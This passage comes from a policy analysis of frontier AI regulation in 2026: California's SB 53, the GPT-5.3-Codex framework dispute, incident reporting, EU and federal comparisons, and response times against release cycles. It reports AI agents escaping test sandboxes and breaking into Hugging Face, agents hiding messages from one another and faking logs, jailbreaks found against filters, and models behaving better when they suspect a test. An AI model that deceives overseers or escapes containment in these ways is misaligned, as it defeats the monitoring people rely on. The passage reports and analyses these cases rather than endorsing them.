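| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks | Large developers | Review it at least once a year |
| Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model | All frontier developers | Before deployment |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury |
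| Send the same office summaries of catastrophic risks from using models internally | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

Large developers must also follow their frameworks and must not mislead the public about whether they do. A large developer that failed to publish promised test results, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, would now risk a penalty.

But SB 53 doesn't set the level of risk at which a company must stop. The company has to explain in its framework how it chooses its thresholds and applies its safeguards, but it can make both as strict or as lax as it likes. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Seoul commitments already allowed changes that a company explained publicly, so SB 53 mainly adds the 30-day deadline.

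Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. Customers and victims cannot sue over a breach of the framework duties, but employees can sue if a company punishes them for reporting a danger. The smallest companies required to publish a framework have revenue of about $500 million a year, or $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue for any of them.

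Suppose a company's safety framework required it to delay a release, at a cost of $20 million. If the company had a 50% chance of being penalised for ignoring the framework, and cared only about money, it would comply only if it expected a court to count at least 40 violations. If it expected fewer, damage to its reputation could make up some of the difference between the expected penalty and the cost of the delay.

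California lawmakers had considered a stronger version of the law. An analysis for the state Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, required some kinds of incident to be reported only if they cause harm, and excused misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

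The chance of detecting violations may also be low. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

There is little evidence yet that California's SB 53 has led companies to promise less. Three of the four developers that loosened their pledges to pause did so months before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. The fourth, Anthropic, had supported the bill and loosened its pledge after the law took effect.

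### Ordinary errors remain with general law

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from a model doing certain things, such as helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

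If a chatbot gave 10,000 airline passengers the wrong refund rule and each lost $500, the total would be $5 million, or 0.5% of SB 53's damage threshold. The passengers would have to rely on the same general law as Jake Moffatt, as would someone who received dangerous medical advice or a hospital that bought software because of a false accuracy figure. A developer could fully comply with SB 53 while its models became less accurate at everyday tasks.

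### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity at launch. The model succeeded in 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the High threshold.

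The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards its framework required against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. The group read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity capability, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

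OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when High capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But it acknowledged in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could seem to require the safeguards for any internal use of a High model.

Whether OpenAI broke its framework probably depends on how the framework is read. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it wrote that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI did not have what the framework required.

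OpenAI's reading depends on showing that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company had no robust test for this and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The outside evidence is mixed. CAISI, the federal testing body, found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But Irregular, a security company, tested whether the model could plan and carry out multi-stage attacks, and it solved none of the challenges.

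OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that rating out, but it did not treat the model as autonomous, even though its tests for autonomy were weaker. If it had applied the same caution to autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of its framework.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Encode sponsored SB 53, so he is not neutral. But the Midas Project's complaint about timing is hard to answer, because OpenAI could have clarified its framework before releasing the model. Instead, it published the clarification in the same document that announced the release.

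A court could have trouble settling the dispute. Judges often interpret ambiguous wording in a contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project, but when a law imposes a penalty, they sometimes give the defendant the benefit of the doubt, which would favour OpenAI. SB 53 makes an exception for misleading statements made in good faith, but not for breaches of a framework. OpenAI might therefore avoid a penalty for saying that it complied, even if a court found that it had not.

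The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026, no fine, ruling or other official outcome had become public. OpenAI said it would make its intended meaning explicit in future versions of the framework, which would protect it in later cases but would not settle this dispute. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

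SB 53 does not stop a company from releasing a model with known weaknesses. Before one OpenAI release, testers spent 1,375 hours attacking a filter meant to block dangerous cyber requests, using earlier models, and found six complete universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute developed its own in about ten hours. OpenAI disclosed these results, said it would fix the weaknesses, and judged that its other safeguards kept the risk low enough to release the model.

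### The first year of incident reports

The Hugging Face breach in July tested the duty to report incidents. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this was because nobody had died or been injured, and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

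The second reason is debatable. Under SB 53, a developer must report an incident even if nobody is injured when a model deceives it to get round controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law exempts deception during tests designed to elicit it, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. The state could still say that the episode did not materially increase catastrophic risk. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local only that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

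Outsiders cannot find out how many reports the office has received. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online explainer, notes that the reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary without company names, according to the law firm ZwillGen. If that summary shows no incidents, readers will not know whether models behaved well, the definition was too narrow or companies failed to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

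By early December 2026, no penalty or lawsuit under the framework duties had become public, nor had any formal investigation specifically under SB 53. The California Attorney General's Office said in October that it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws, so it may be examining compliance with SB 53 privately. But Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the state's November lawsuit against OpenAI as based on consumer protection and nuisance law.

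Companies did revise their frameworks during the year, but none of the revisions shows that SB 53 made a model more reliable.

Much of what the public learned about escaped agents came from sources other than the reports required by the statute. On 4 August, several state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, accusing it of failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated, and the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published the letter. On 16 September, OpenAI published its own rules for disclosing incidents and said it would lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain". This voluntary promise covers more than the law requires, but OpenAI can withdraw it.

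OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The requirement would cover what happened at Hugging Face. The state would learn what companies found only if lawmakers also required them to report it.

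*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, a software executive who thinks the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals. This concern is a good reason to keep the revenue threshold, which spares small developers the heaviest duties, but a weaker reason to let the largest developers train models without such monitoring.

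Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill would also have required annual outside audits, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In February 2026, Wiener said it was too soon to judge SB 53 and that an audit requirement might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

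Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend the law as a way to gather evidence for better rules. They think California still needs to strengthen independent assessment and ensure companies report enough about serious incidents. Some of their contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the reports. Their argument is reasonable, but a law meant to produce evidence should at least have recorded the most serious publicly known escape of its first year.

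### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish frameworks. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
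|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for the strictest duties | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations, above which the law presumes "systemic risk" |
| Usual time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

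The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million, more than the cost of delaying many releases.

The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. If the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute arose in Europe, officials could ask for the internal evidence on autonomy and decide whether the safeguards were adequate, regardless of what the company intended its framework to require. By early December, the Commission had held these powers for only four months, which is little time for a case to go from a document request to a fine.

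Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it must still comply with the AI Act and show by other means that it does.

Under the safety chapter, a company still chooses many of its own thresholds, but it must give its framework to the Commission's AI Office and, with some exceptions, have outsiders evaluate its models. It does not always have to publish the full framework, so Mistral could comply in Europe without keeping the promise it made at Seoul.

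The Code also covers some incidents in which nobody is hurt. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could plausibly qualify, although the company might argue that the AI Act doesn't cover an unreleased model in an internal test.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws because all three are built around published safety frameworks, but the Illinois law also requires audits. Auditors could help detect violations, since they can ask for records that a company has not published. They would still have to interpret ambiguous frameworks, and they could find that a company had fully complied with a weak one.

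### Whether federal law will override the states

A federal statute can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed one for frontier AI, and SB 53 remained in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

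President Trump then tried to discourage such laws. His December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some of these laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that privacy advocates dispute the agency's power to do this.

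Federal pressure can weaken state rules even if no court strikes them down. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any judge ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a bill similar to SB 53 passed a House committee without opposition. The White House then called it "unfixable", and it failed in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

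The main bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which together cover most of SB 53. On 19 November, one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a revised version that would set a federal minimum and leave more protective state laws in force. She had not yet released the full text.

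Someone would have to decide which law is more protective. If a federal law gave companies 15 days to report any break-in, and a state law gave them 72 hours but covered only break-ins that injured someone, each would be stricter in one respect.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports the industry's argument that companies need consistent rules across all 50 states and that conflicting rules burden small businesses most. At the same event, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected to a proposed three-year limit on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

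Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, but according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it is still unclear what the party will do about AI. The FRONTIER Act would preserve general law, so states could still bring deception and nuisance cases even if Congress restricted their frontier AI statutes.

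## How response times compare with model releases

Governments and companies responded to some AI failures in 2026 within days and to others only after months. Whether a response comes in time depends partly on how soon developers replace the model that failed.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one capability index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

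That pace continued into the summer. In Epoch AI data downloaded on 1 September, Claude Fable 5 took the lead on 9 June and still held it on 13 August, the date of the latest release listed. The 17 leaders since GPT-4 held the lead for a median of 49 days, counting Claude Fable 5's lead as at least 65 days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Online Tech Tips' *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). The model set a new record of 174 points, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*.

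### Why time at the top is not the release interval

Epoch AI lists 41 models from the first half of 2026, or one every four or five days, but only four of them took the lead on the index. Anthropic alone released seven models between 5 February and 24 July, about one every four weeks. Its safety staff therefore had to test new models nearly twice as often as the lead changed.

A company can also release models quickly without leading. Fortune (2026) reported that Google released four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days, while its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its June date. In early September, Google's best model ranked tenth on a rival index run by Artificial Analysis. By early November, Google led that index with Gemini 4 Carbon, until Fable 5.2 overtook it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Later that month, Artificial Analysis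 (2026) said Google was still speeding up its releases.

Small differences in score can also decide which model leads. In an earlier edition of Epoch AI's index, Fable 5 scored 161.00, behind GPT-5.5 Pro on 161.29. In the September edition, Fable 5 led by 162.48 to 161.71, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds new results. Both gaps are well within the margin of error.

The index measures capability, so a new leader may be no more reliable than the old one. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the top two on the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

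Seven weeks is still a useful unit for comparing response times, because safety frameworks and frontier AI statutes mainly concern the most capable models. Four weeks may be more accurate for the staff who test a company's models.

### How long companies test

The White House and Seoul commitments call for testing before release but set no minimum time for it, and companies rarely say how many days their testers had. One of the few publicly reported testing times is for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests in a week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

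The best comparison from 2026 is GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave it to a small group of partners on 26 June and released it generally on 9 July, which gave government testers 13 days, though they may have started earlier or finished sooner. For Fable 5.2, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR as outside organisations that tested the underlying model before release, but the length of their tests is not public.

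Testers can find many weaknesses in a week. The Institute's experts have found universal jailbreaks with between ten minutes and about ten hours of work. Repairing a weakness and testing the repair take longer. If testers find a serious jailbreak on the fifth day of a seven-day test, the developer's promise to test does not determine whether it will postpone the launch, release the model with the weakness, or release it with a hurried repair that testers have had little time to attack.

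### When the safety report arrives

Companies also promised the White House to publish a report on each significant new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about its safety testing, according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered the release "experimental". On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which it promised a fuller technical report later.

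Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card on the day OpenAI's o3 overtook it on Epoch AI's index. The public therefore had no safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro while it was the most capable model on the index. Google has also said that it gave the model to the UK AI Security Institute only after release.

British lawmakers later called the delay a "failure to honour" Google's Seoul commitments, in a letter that Fortune (2025) reported that August. Google had already told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged was "inaccurate". The White House text set no deadline for reports, which supports Google's denial if that promise is read literally. The "experimental" label is a much weaker defence, because anyone could use the model free of charge and the label would not deter someone seeking help with an attack.

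Like Google, OpenAI published late. It took weeks to publish a card for its Deep Research model in early 2025, as Fortune (2025) noted in April.

The available dates from 2026 are better for OpenAI. It published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex on the day of the release, 5 February. Anthropic's test results for Fable 5.2 were in the press a day after its release. A fair comparison for Google would need the card's publication date for each model it released in 2026, and nobody appears to have compiled these.

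The voluntary promise cannot be credited with this improvement, because SB 53 began requiring such reports five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI might have published on time without the promise or the law. Publishing on release day also gives outsiders no chance to object beforehand. The Midas Project, for example, could dispute OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex only after customers had the model.

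### Response times in days

The table gives one or two public cases for each kind of response. The last column shows the number of days divided by 49, the median number of days at the top of Epoch AI's index.

| Response | Start | End | Days | Median leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order: export controls on Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 (release) | 12 June 2026 (order) | 3 | 0.1 |
| Company disclosure: OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face breach | 13 July 2026 (breach ends) | 21 July 2026 (public statement) | 8 | 0.2 |
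| Safeguard repair: new classifier for Fable 5 | 12 June 2026 (order) | 1 July 2026 (model returns) | 19 | 0.4 |
| Framework revision: OpenAI's rules for disclosing incidents | 13 July 2026 (breach ends) | 16 September 2026 (publication) | 65 | 1.3 |
| Company disclosure: the Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 (intrusion, Canberra time) | 10 September 2026 (email to the agency) | 83 | 1.7 |
| Statute: SB 53 | 29 September 2025 (signing) | 1 January 2026 (takes effect) | 94 | 1.9 |
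| State suit: California against OpenAI | 13 July 2026 (breach ends) | 16 November 2026 (filing) | 126 | 2.6 |
| Court decision: Moffatt against Air Canada | November 2022 (wrong answer) | February 2024 (ruling) | about 450 | about 9 |

These are individual cases and not averages. Another jailbreak might take a day or a year to repair.

California sued on November 16, 126 days after the Hugging Face breach ended on July 13. That is about 2.6 times the median lead of 49 days. Fable 5 led the index when OpenAI's agents broke in, and Fable 5.2 had set its record a week before the state sued.

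The length of the wait depends on the start date. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state calls the breach "entirely foreseeable". If so, the count could start on 26 May, when OpenAI staff first noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, and the wait would be 174 days, or 3.6 leads. But the state could not have acted on a warning that only OpenAI had seen. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state's investigation became public in September, when at least 50 of the 126 days had passed.

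Other rows have similar problems. The time for SB 53 leaves out the months lawmakers spent on the bill and on an earlier one that the governor vetoed in 2024. OpenAI's disclosure rules add to its policies but did not change the level of risk at which it must stop. Anthropic replaced its main framework in February 2026, after about nine months, but no single failure prompted the revision, so there is no natural date to start counting from. Moffatt's wait equals nine leads at the recent pace, but GPT-4 led the index for most of that wait.

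Even the fastest response in the table would have been too slow for the breach, which lasted about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Only the company running an agent can respond while an attack is under way. OpenAI detected another agent's escape within minutes on 20 September, but the state alleges that the training run continued for two more hours before staff stepped in. No commitment limits how long a company can take to step in after detecting an escape.

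### Slow rules and quick repairs

A model remains in use long after it loses the lead, so the law has more time to respond than the table suggests. GPT-4o led the index for 38 days in 2024, but OpenAI kept it in its consumer app until February 2026, about 21 months after releasing it. If someone had sued 126 days after the release, most of those 21 months would have remained. Even a ruling that took as long as Moffatt's would have come before OpenAI retired the model.

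A rule can also apply to models that do not exist yet. Suppose a company releases a model every 28 days for three years, 39 in all, and each would have one serious failure. A rule that takes effect after 126 days misses the first four models and covers the other 35. Preventing 30% of their failures would avoid about ten, while a repair that takes 19 days but fixes one flaw in one model would avoid one.

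The rule's advantage shrinks if it goes out of date. If the rule became 10% less effective with each new model, because the technology changed or attackers adapted, it would prevent about three failures over the three years. If it became 30% less effective each time, it would prevent only one, the same as the quick repair. So how long a rule stays effective can matter more than whether it takes one month or four to arrive.

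A quick repair can also achieve very little. In July, OpenAI's agents got out through a different flaw a day after tests resumed. Repairs can even help attackers. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, studied repairs that had not yet reached users and used them to attack six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. An AI developer can avoid some of this risk by updating its own service for everyone at once, but it cannot update copies of a model that people have downloaded.

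### Responding to one model or setting a standard

The export order on Fable 5 took three days but set no standard for other companies. SB 53 took about three months to take effect and set a weak standard, but that standard has applied to every covered model since. A company that now repeated Google's 22-day delay with a covered model would break existing law.

A company can also set itself a lasting standard. Anthropic runs its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model can solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5, released in June, used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released in November. The failure rate fell by more than 90% in five months, a better record than separate repairs would usually produce.

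But Anthropic ran this test itself, and the drop may overstate the improvement. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, some of the improvement could disappear in ordinary use. Anthropic also has no obligation to keep running the test or publishing the results.

California's suit could become either kind of response. If the court only fines OpenAI for what happened in July, the company could test its next model in an environment as poorly contained as the last one. But the state also wants to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Such an order would also cover OpenAI's later models, but not other companies' models.

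How long such an order stayed useful would depend on its wording. The Associated Press reports that the state cites OpenAI's own research, published in November, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. An order to stop any escaped agent within five minutes, and to prove this ability in a drill before each new training run, would still apply the same limit to a more capable model.
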